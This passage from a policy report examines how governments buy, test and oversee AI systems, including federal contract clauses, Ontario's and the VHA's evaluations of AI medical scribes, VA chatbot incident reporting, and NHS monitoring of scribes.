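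Other terms concern political neutrality. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, has issued guidance on using and buying AI under an executive order on American leadership in AI. After a separate order against "woke AI", it issued a memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles". Tillipman describes how the Department of Energy turned these principles into a contract clause. The department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for award and payment, and warns that a breach may end the contract. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a developer that never handles government data could be bound by the department's neutrality requirement but not by GSA's rules on reporting weakened safeguards.

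The principles call for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but agencies have no standard way to assess either, according to *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026). The paper cites tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. It is unclear how much skew should rule a model out, so for now the clause mostly produces promises from suppliers rather than evidence.

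GSA has since dropped most of this language. In its current clause, it asks contractors to use reasonable efforts to make models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. This is much closer to a safety requirement, because a confidently wrong answer about eligibility can cause someone to lose their benefits. The government can use its testing right to check the models' answers.

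Governments are also concerned with national origin. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the clause, defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, citing OMB's buying memorandum, M-25-22. The European Commission has proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. Governments may have good reasons to care where a system comes from and who controls the servers, but this information doesn't show how often a model invents a regulation.

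An earlier GSA draft also sought a licence to use suppliers' systems "for any lawful Government purpose", but Crowell & Moring say the June version dropped it. The term concerned what the government could do with a model, a central question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is discussed later.

### How a voluntary test becomes a condition of sale

Ordinary contracts may not reach a developer's unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a voluntary process for the government to examine them. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft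 allowed 90 days. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

OpenAI said within days that it would take part. Tillipman asks why companies would welcome an order that can't compel them. She answers that they expected to help write the terms, and that joining a voluntary scheme gives them a good argument against a compulsory one. She adds that they want to sell to the government, which can make participation a condition of doing business in any of three ways.

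- **Congress can legislate.** Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, other buyers began asking for the same documents, and many companies found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two versions. No such law exists for frontier models.
- **The executive branch can change its buying rules.** A president signs an order, OMB issues a memorandum, and agencies put the policy into regulations, deviations and contracts. The "unbiased AI" requirements took this route.
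- **A single agency can act through its own purchases.** It can reward participation when it scores bids, or consider it when deciding whether a bidder is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor can also demand participation from the developer whose model it uses. None of this requires a government-wide rule.

A buyer can make participation a minimum requirement or a scoring advantage. Under a requirement, a developer that hasn't taken part can't win. Under a scoring advantage, it can still bid, but a rival that took part may get a better technical rating or be judged less risky. Tillipman argues that the advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. If two bids are otherwise equal, a few points for participation decide the contract, which gives the loser a strong reason to take part next time. Once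 most bidders take part, making participation a requirement meets less resistance.

Her main precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving the security of cloud services. It began as OMB guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling them to agencies, and was later written into law. She also cites the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. Defence contracts can now require suppliers to have a specified CMMC level.

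The CMMC example also shows how such a process can stall. Tillipman acknowledges that contractors narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years. Three weeks after her article appeared, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, suspended the move to the scheme's second phase, according to a contracting memo (Department of War, 2026). FedRAMP supports her prediction better, though cloud security is easier to standardise than the behaviour of a general-purpose model.

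Even if Tillipman's prediction is right, participation may give agencies little evidence they can use. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". She stresses that the "covered" label marks a model as risky enough to need special handling and does not certify it as safe. An agency might still treat participation as a credential, because its buyers generally lack the expertise to judge a model's cyber capabilities. It would not necessarily know what the testers had found.

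Tillipman wants the government to publish its testing method, except for classified threat details, and to accredit outside assessors. Buyers could then at least see what the credential meant. She opposes publishing the test questions because developers could train their models to pass.

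## Comparing AI products before purchase: two tests of AI scribes

An agency with the right to test products also needs a test to run. The simplest kind to build is a comparison, in which every competing product gets the same material and people who know the work mark the results. Two public bodies have done this with AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested scribes while choosing suppliers. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, compared 11 scribes with human clinicians.

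Scribes suit this kind of test because a recording of the consultation contains most of what the note should say. A marker can listen to it and check whether the note names the right drug. Some errors take more judgement to spot. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. A check for matching words would have missed the error because the clinician had mentioned a splint.

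These tests measure a whole product. A scribe turns speech into text and then the text into a note, and either step can introduce a wrong drug name. A poor score can therefore help a hospital choose a scribe, but it doesn't show that the language model inside was at fault.

### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario wanted a list of approved suppliers from which doctors, nurse practitioners and other health workers could choose a scribe. It sent every bidder recordings of the same two simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

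The Auditor General of Ontario's audit *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made the results public. All 20 approved suppliers had submitted notes with errors. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added information that nobody had mentioned, including blood tests and a referral for therapy. Some notes stated "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. Seventeen scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

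The test showed what kinds of error to expect, but two recordings are far too few to estimate how often they occur. If a scribe makes a serious error in one consultation out of ten, it has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of making none in two recordings. A buyer would need 29 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

Twelve products got the drug wrong, perhaps because they were poor at drug names or because the name was hard to hear. The evaluators could have told which if clinicians had written notes from the same recordings, but the audit describes no such comparison.

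The suppliers signed a statement that their notes were unedited, but nobody watched them produce the notes. The auditor warned that a supplier could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If a scribe makes an error on half its attempts, for example, running it five times gives a supplier a 97% chance of at least one error-free note to submit. Either kind of cheating would have made the products look better than they were, so the errors the evaluators found are, if anything, an underestimate.

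### How an inaccurate scribe could win approval

Accuracy made up 20 of the 530 points in Supply Ontario's scoring.

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average for the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
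| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside auditor's security report | 20 | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

A bidder needed 371 points to pass, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy (worth 20 points), system security (63) and bias controls (10) could still reach 437. If it also scored zero for the security report and the threat and privacy assessments, it could reach 407 and still pass.

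Ontario gave almost eight times as many points for presence in the province, including ownership and headquarters location, as for accuracy. A bidder that scored zero on local presence could reach at most 371 points, so it would have needed full marks on everything else. Ontario may have good reasons to support local companies, but under these rules a bidder could make up for inaccurate notes much more easily than for lacking a local presence.

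These calculations show what the rules allowed. In practice, the approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, which is mediocre but not very poor.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's view that accuracy, bias and security needed more weight, arguing that the scored criteria and mandatory requirements together gave them enough. This would be a good argument if officials had checked the mandatory requirements, because a checked requirement works like a minimum score. But bidders only had to attest that they met these requirements, including one to generate comprehensive notes. Seventeen of the 20 suppliers that passed this stage then missed key details in the agency's own test.

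Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents, and the rules let bidders promise to provide them later. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the public page for the scheme, nevertheless tells buyers that suppliers were required to provide at least one recognised certification. The page also lists 29 suppliers, nine more than the audit covered.

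The Auditor General of Ontario made several other recommendations, and the agency accepted most of them at least in part. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and said current contracts already required an annual security report. It will ask future bidders for the results of bias tests, whereas this time they only had to describe their processes. The auditor had also suggested that the agency could run bias tests itself. The agency agreed with a recommendation to make live demonstrations mandatory, but promised only to "consider" them. It also said it would look into whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had read each note.

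The recommendations don't include having Supply Ontario repeat the accuracy test on the products it has already approved, and the scheme runs until April 2028. Until then, patients depend mainly on doctors to catch the errors. Under OntarioMD's guidelines, doctors should review the notes, but they don't have to confirm in the software that they have done so.

### Eleven scribes against human clinicians

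The VHA study compared AI scribes with human note-takers, which Ontario's test did not. Ashok Reddy, a primary care physician at the Veterans Affairs hospital system in Seattle, and his colleagues published it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits, with trained actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote notes from the same recordings. The raters did not know which notes came from software.

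The study involved 18 clinicians and 30 raters, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner, a journal for clinicians in US government health services, and NEJM Clinician both report three human notes, 11 AI notes and six raters for each visit. Over the five visits, this makes 15 human notes, 55 AI notes and five groups of six raters, which accounts for all 30 raters. Three clinicians per visit would make only 15, and none of these sources explains the other three.

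The raters used a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which awards up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from fabricated content, for a maximum of 50. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a medical news report, gives the scores for all five visits.

| Simulated visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
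|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps were statistically significant and the last two were not. With only three human notes per visit, the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points.

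The noisy visit accounts for more than half of the overall difference. Without it, the average gap falls from 8.6 points across all five visits to 4.9. A score of 20.3 is about two points out of five for each quality, which suggests that many of the notes were close to useless. Only one recording had background noise, so there is no way to tell from this study how much of that visit's gap came from the noise and how much from the rest of the visit.

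Better microphones probably wouldn't remove the whole difference. The heart failure visit had no reported noise, masks or accents, yet the scribes still scored significantly lower. Across all the visits, they did worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, where they trailed by 1.0 to 1.2 points out of five (HealthDay, 2026).

The scoring system gives all ten qualities equal weight, so a note with a dangerous error can still score well. A note that named the wrong drug but was otherwise excellent might get two points for accuracy and full marks for everything else. Its total of 47 would be higher than the clinicians' average on any of the visits. Ontario's evaluators would have recorded the wrong drug as a specific error, but they did not measure the note's overall quality. A buyer needs both a count of dangerous errors and an overall rating. In an editorial published with the VHA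 study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group asked future researchers to define how much each aspect of quality matters.

### The choice of human baseline

The VHA's clinicians wrote their notes for a study, with no patients waiting, so they probably took more care than they would at the end of a long clinic. But they worked from recordings of visits that other people had conducted, and not having met the patients may have made their notes worse.

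Another evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, used notes from ordinary practice and got the opposite result. It compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by a scribe for the same appointment. The scribe averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians 34.6. The scribe scored higher on thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which the VHA's scribes did worst, but slightly lower on accuracy. The sample was small, and all the AI notes came from one technology. Both results could still be right, because a scribe may write better notes than a clinician in a hurry but worse notes than one with time to spare.

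For a hospital, the ordinary note is the more relevant baseline because that is what the scribe would replace. An even better test would also include the note that enters the patient's record after a clinician has corrected the AI draft. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on these edited notes. The VHA could study them by giving some clinicians an AI draft and the usual few minutes to correct it, then mixing the corrected notes in with the others.

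### What makes a comparison informative

*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate VHA test with specialists. In February 2025, 16 specialists saw simulated patients while two unnamed AI scribes listened to the same visits.

| Feature | Ontario | VHA, primary care | VHA, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
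| Same input for every product | Yes, two recordings | Yes, five recordings | Yes, live visits |
| Raters blinded | None described | Yes | No, they had conducted the visits |
| Human notes for comparison | No | Three per visit | No |
| Live operation | No | No, notes made from recordings | Yes |
| Minimum score for accuracy | No | Not part of the study | Not part of the study |
| Published scores for named products | No | No | No |

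Giving every scribe the same recordings matters because consultations vary so much. In the VHA's primary care study, the scribes' average score ranged from 20.3 to 38.7 depending on the visit. If one supplier had chosen the noisy recording and another the new-patient visit, the difference in their scores would have reflected the recordings more than the products.

Blinding protects the ratings from raters' existing opinions of AI or of a particular supplier. It takes little work, since an assistant only has to remove the names and put the notes in a common layout. The layout matters because a scribe's usual headings could reveal which product wrote a note.

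Live operation reveals problems that a buyer might never learn about if the supplier produced sample notes in its own office and could fix any faults before sending the notes. In the specialists' test, one scribe averaged 38.3 out of 50 and the other 33.1. The lower-scoring scribe had technical reliability problems, but when it worked, the specialists often preferred how it organised its notes. A buyer might reasonably ask the supplier to fix the reliability problems and then test the scribe again.

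Supply Ontario may have found it hard to arrange live tests for so many bidders, but it could have tested only the strongest ones live. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how McLeod Health, a non-academic health system, narrowed the market to four suppliers, tested them in a live patient simulation, and then ran a 90-day pilot.

A minimum score that allowed no errors would have disqualified all 20 of Ontario's approved suppliers. A buyer could instead use the human baseline, requiring a scribe to make at most as many dangerous errors as clinicians do on the same recordings, and set a separate minimum for overall quality. If the rule had been to reject any scribe that recorded the wrong drug, at most eight of the 20 would have passed.

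### Which product, and which version

A doctor in Ontario can look up the names of the approved suppliers but can't tell from the audit which of them recorded the correct drug. The VHA's results are also anonymous. Federal Practitioner reports that Reddy and his colleagues wrote, "given contractual limitations, we cannot interpret the results for specific vendors". The averages could therefore hide large differences between vendors. In the noisy visit, all 11 scribes may have done badly, or a few may have failed completely while the others performed adequately.

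This is especially frustrating because the study was part of a competition to find suppliers for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the VHA's parent department. ExecutiveGov lists 15 finalists for the scribe track. FedScoop's *VA plans to award AI tech sprint winners contracts* reports that the department later planned to give contracts to two of them, Abridge and Nuance, without further competition. By 2025 it was planning to roll out scribes from Abridge and Knowtex, another finalist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. Other hospitals and the public still don't know how these products scored, though officials may have known.

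Other researchers have been able to name products. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, identifies its two scribes as Nabla and Microsoft's DAX. The physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. In a smaller trial, cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, DAX scored 39 points and Abridge 36.5 on the same kind of scale the VHA used. Public buyers could publish equally specific results if they secured the right to do so beforehand.

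The results also need version numbers and dates, because suppliers update their products often. Ontario's scheme took effect on 27 April 2025, so the versions it tested were at least 19 months old by December 2026. The VHA's were probably older, because its competition ran from January to May 2024, according to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024). If the scribes produced their notes during that period, the versions tested were about two years old when the study came out and about two and a half by December 2026. Several generations of language models have appeared since then, so the scores are a poor guide to how often today's scribes make mistakes.

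The best remedy is to repeat the test whenever a supplier makes a major change. Reddy told a medical conference that scribes should be evaluated before, during and after their introduction (Melillo, 2026). Shared facilities could spread the cost. The US government's USAi platform, discussed later, is a similar arrangement that lets federal agencies compare models.

Reusing the old recordings would make results easier to compare over time, but suppliers have already had access to them and could tune their products to them. A buyer should therefore keep some recordings that no supplier has seen and replace them as they are used. The work would be modest. To test one updated scribe on five new visits, with six raters per visit, the VHA would need 30 ratings of AI notes, plus enough human notes that raters couldn't assume a note was written by AI.

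## Reporting AI incidents in public services

A test before purchase covers a few recordings and one version of each product. Once thousands of staff use a tool every day, the institution learns about many of the tool's failures only if somebody reports them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is a failure that somebody caught before it caused harm. Hospitals have collected reports of incidents and near misses for decades, mostly about drugs, falls and equipment, so they seem well placed to do the same for AI.

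A doctor might ask a chatbot to summarise a patient's recent care before an operation. If the summary leaves out a blood thinner, the patient may bleed heavily. People outside the ward can learn from the error only after several steps, and if one fails, the later ones usually don't happen. Someone has to notice that the drug was missing, connect the omission to the chatbot and file a report. The hospital then has to code the report as AI-related so that an analyst can find it and compare it with similar ones. Finally, somebody has to tell the developer and the other hospitals that use the same model.

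### Two general chatbots in clinical use

The best-documented case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an audit body that also reports to Congress, began reviewing the use of chatbots in patient care in October 2025. It published one finding early because of the risk to patients. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in January, warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

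VA lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical details with a prompt and can copy the answer into the patient's record. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site, but VA can't measure how much of that use involves patient care. The inspectors' best evidence came from an app where staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarising care.

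VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". This federal label applies to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as health and safety. Agencies must test such tools before deployment, assess their impact, monitor their performance and provide human oversight. VA did not apply the label to the chatbots, although most of the shared clinical prompts were for much the same work as the scribe does. Yet it considered 68% of the 253 uses of AI it listed in its health service in January 2026 to be high-impact, as U.S. Medicine reports.

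VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds links to websites while a chatbot writes new content, such as a record entry drafted from a transcript. The difference also affects investigators, who can usually find the web page from which a doctor copied a wrong dose but may get a different answer when they ask a chatbot the same question again.

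One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This was consistent with a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, which directed agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but also to keep safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. A chatbot is harder for VA to test than a scribe, which has one job, because staff can ask a chatbot for almost anything. But VA could at least have tested the 56 shared prompts for drafting notes. The inspectors took this kind of care when they used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the originals.

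### Where reports get lost

VA has no error rate for the chatbots. The inspectors cited a published study of AI-written clinical documentation, which found a hallucination (fabrication) rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The study classed 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions as major, so the rates of major error were about 0.7% for fabrications and 0.6% for omissions. A major fabrication was one that could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. These figures can't be applied directly to VA's chatbots, but they make it unlikely that a large group of clinicians would see no serious errors.

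Many clinicians won't notice the errors. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, has described simulations in which physicians received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

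A doctor who catches an error may just correct it without reporting it. In 2025, a GP commented on an article in Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, about the regulator's request for reports of suspected inaccuracies. The GP found the request "a bit odd" because they had assumed AI notes were first drafts. Most doctors probably see it the same way, and reporting every correction would take far too long. But these corrections are near misses, and without some record of them the institution loses warnings that come before a patient is harmed.

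If the error gets through, the next person to read the record may not know that a chatbot wrote part of it. The surgeon in the example might blame the referring doctor or the pharmacy. VA has no way to identify AI-written text in its records, so an investigator who suspects a chatbot can't check. Automatic labels would help, although a note is hard to label when a clinician has rewritten half the draft.

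Staff may not report an error even after they have noticed it and traced it to the AI. More than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never reach official reports, according to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. That estimate covers adverse events in general. A clinician has an extra reason not to report an AI error in a note she signed, because she is responsible for the note. VA's planned guidance on chatbots will include penalties for inappropriate use, which might deter careless use but could also persuade staff to leave the chatbot out of their reports.

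VA and the military health service share a reporting system, Joint Patient Safety Reporting, which combines their data for quantitative and comparative analysis (Defense Health Agency, *Joint Patient Safety Reporting*, 2025). At the time of the review, the system had no category for AI. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision.

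The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. When the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI, they found none. The centre's AI lead explained that a patient safety manager may categorise an event by the patient's outcome without identifying the chatbot's role. For example, the bleeding patient might appear as a medication event. Because so many people use the tools, the empty search is much better evidence that incidents are not being reported properly than that the chatbots are safe.

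A similar search in Pennsylvania did find some cases. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched a limited sample of hospital reports and found that most of those involving AI described it preventing or detecting a problem, such as an abnormality on a scan that a person had missed. Very few described AI as a cause. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) presents the search as a preliminary exploration and acknowledges that it may miss events unless reporters write "AI" or name the product. The authority now asks them to do both. Staff may also find it easier to credit AI for raising an alarm than to blame it for leaving out a sentence.

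Adding a category is sensible, but it won't fix most of these problems because staff can use it only once they suspect AI was involved. MedStar's reporting system already lets staff indicate that AI may have caused a safety issue. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff often don't make the connection. Duke Health, another US health system, is adding a similar flag, and clinicians there who understand AI also review some of the reports. They may recognise a chatbot's role that the person who filed the report missed.

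Counts of AI incidents also depend on how AI is defined. A 2026 activity in a US quality programme for clinicians, reproduced in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, encourages practices to add a field for events attributable to AI. The activity defines AI as any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. A count using this definition could mix chatbot errors with faults in ordinary software that has existed for decades.

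Someone also has to look for patterns across incidents. VA's AI leaders did not coordinate with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots, and the centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health. If a shared prompt had caused doctors in ten hospitals to miss a drug, nobody would have had the data or the working relationship needed to identify the common cause.

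The inspectors also did not send their findings directly to the companies involved. The distribution list for the June report includes congressional committees, veterans' organisations and federal oversight offices, but no supplier or developer. Anyone can read the report online, but it contains no examples of faulty output that a developer could use to improve a model.

### How the department responded

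The January warning had some effect before the full report came out. VA's AI leaders put a patient safety representative on an AI subcommittee, and the National Center for Patient Safety planned to work with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category. The centre also planned to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

In June, the inspectors made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs the health service:

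1. Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chatbots.
3. Build monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to identify and report AI-related events.

The department agreed with the second and third, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. It promised guidance on testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and training. These would be substantial changes, but clinicians already have the chatbots, and the target date is 15 months after the first warning.

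In July 2026, the web page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* listed all three recommendations as open. John Bartrum, the under secretary who had signed the response, left his post that month (Kime, 2026, *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*). In November, *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies, still gave April 2027 as the target date.

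Meanwhile, VA was planning to expand its use of the AI scribe under a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). The joint reporting system is also being upgraded, with a new standard form, sections for virtual care and patient transport, and a method for classifying human error (Navy Medicine, March 2026). The newsletter describing the upgrade does not mention an AI category, though a later update could add one.

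### What the number of reports can show

Even a working category would produce numbers that are easy to misread. If a health service produced one million AI-drafted notes a year and one in 10,000 led to harm, it would have 100 harmful events. If staff reported 5% of them, in line with the estimate for adverse events in general, the service would receive five reports.

A reporting rate this low can occur without anyone behaving badly. If staff notice a quarter of the events, connect half of those to the AI, and report 40% of the events they connect to it, they report 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5% of all events.

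If an update to the model then doubles the harm rate, the next year brings 200 harmful events and ten reports. An analyst sees reports rise from five to ten, which chance could easily explain. If the true rate had stayed the same, 15 reports over the two years would split at least as unevenly as ten to five about 30% of the time. The analyst would have little reason to raise an alarm, even though 100 more patients were harmed than the year before.

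In a larger service with ten million notes a year, the reports would rise from 50 to 100, and chance would almost never produce a rise that large. But the analyst still couldn't tell whether the model had become more harmful or staff had started reporting 10% of events instead of 5%. VA's new category and training should increase reporting, so a later rise in reports could be a sign that they worked. The department would also need to know how often clinicians use the chatbots, because twice as many notes would produce twice as many reports at the same rate of harm.

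The NHS's national recording system in England, Learn from Patient Safety Events, receives about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021) warns that the data don't give the actual number of incidents or show whether an organisation is safe. The data partly reflect how willing staff are to record problems, so a hospital with many AI reports may be safer than one with none.

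Reports are much better at revealing new kinds of failure than at measuring how often they happen, because a single good description can be enough to reveal one. In one Pennsylvania case, a new AI program for a patient-monitoring device produced so many notifications that they overwhelmed staff, who reportedly took longer to identify an urgent finding. A laboratory test of the program's accuracy could easily have missed this problem, since every notification might have been correct. A hospital that knows about such a failure can look for it elsewhere. To measure how often it happens, the hospital has to check a random sample of cases, including those that nobody complained about.

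### Health and aviation channels compared

The English system for reporting patient safety events is largely voluntary and accepts free text, so staff can describe an AI error in their own words. NHS England's overview, *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, doesn't mention a separate category for AI. According to the overview, the service routinely shares its data with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers.

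The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected problems with medicines and medical devices. Wessex LMCs' *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), from a group of committees that represent GPs, advises practices to use the scheme if an AI product that counts as a medical device adversely affects diagnosis or treatment. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that only some scribing products count as medical devices, depending on what they can do.

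The scheme received only five reports about AI voice tools in one 12-month period, according to Health Service Journal figures republished by the charity Patient Safety Learning. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told the journal that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it, so the five reports can't show how often scribes fail. They do show that some failures have little to do with the language model.

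In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and they must also report certain malfunctions. This duty makes FDA reporting stronger than a voluntary channel, but general chatbots such as VA GPT and Copilot Chat probably fall outside it because they aren't sold as medical devices. For AI products that do qualify, *From model failure to system harm* notes that event counts lack reliable figures for how often people used the product. The counts often can't isolate the AI's contribution either.

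Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards with less fear of blame through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally won't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Expert analysts read the reports, alert people who can fix urgent hazards, and publish a searchable database. The system works partly because NASA doesn't employ the pilots or punish them. A health service could similarly have an outside body receive reports of AI incidents, and protect clinicians who admit that they relied on a faulty AI draft.

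| Channel | What people report | How AI appears | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Patient Safety Reporting (US) | Errors and near misses in veterans' and military health care | No category at the time of the VA review | Safety staff in both health services |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (England) | Incidents, risks and examples of good care | In free text | NHS England and the Care Quality Commission |
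| Yellow Card (UK) | Suspected problems with medicines and devices | In reports about AI products that count as devices | MHRA |
| Medical device reports (US) | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | In reports about AI products that count as devices | FDA |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Mistakes and hazards in aviation | No special role | People who can fix the hazard, and the public |

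None of the official descriptions of these channels mentions a regular route to frontier developers. The device schemes come closest because they involve the manufacturer. Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* explains that in Britain the maker of a medical device has a legal duty to monitor it after sale. But if a scribe runs on another company's model, this duty alone doesn't guarantee that the other company hears about a fault. VA built VA GPT itself, so it would have to contact the model's developer directly.

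A developer could do little with a report that "the AI left out a drug". *From model failure to system harm* proposes that each report identify the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did next and how serious the consequences were. For the bleeding patient, the input would include a confidential medical record, which the hospital can't simply send to a technology company. The hospital could instead write a similar record for an invented patient and run the same prompt several times. If the chatbot kept leaving out the blood thinner, the hospital could send the developer this example to reproduce, and other hospitals could use it to test their own tools.

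## Monitoring AI in routine use: the National Health Service in England

A hospital that wants to measure how often an AI scribe leaves a patient's allergy out of the note has to keep checking random samples of notes for as long as staff use the scribe. This is monitoring, the continuing measurement of an AI system's outputs and effects in routine use. The NHS in England is a useful case because it is urging hospitals and GP practices to adopt scribes, and its staff and outside researchers have published a good deal about the results.

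### How a monitoring system works

Suppose a hospital uses a scribe for 10,000 consultations a month. A basic monitoring system would work like this:

1. Record which version of the scribe wrote each note, and the type of consultation, such as a first appointment or a visit with an interpreter.
2. Draw a random sample of the scribe's drafts.
3. Have a clinician check each draft against a recording of the consultation, or against later facts such as a test result, and count the serious errors.
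4. Compare the error rate with earlier months, earlier versions and other hospitals.
5. Investigate if the number of errors passes a threshold set in advance.
6. Act on the findings, for example by warning staff, returning to the previous version or switching the scribe off.

The sample has to include the AI scribe's unedited drafts. A signed note reflects the combined performance of the scribe and the clinician who corrected the draft, which matters more to the patient but can hide a decline in the software. A hospital that keeps both versions can also measure what share of the errors its clinicians catch.

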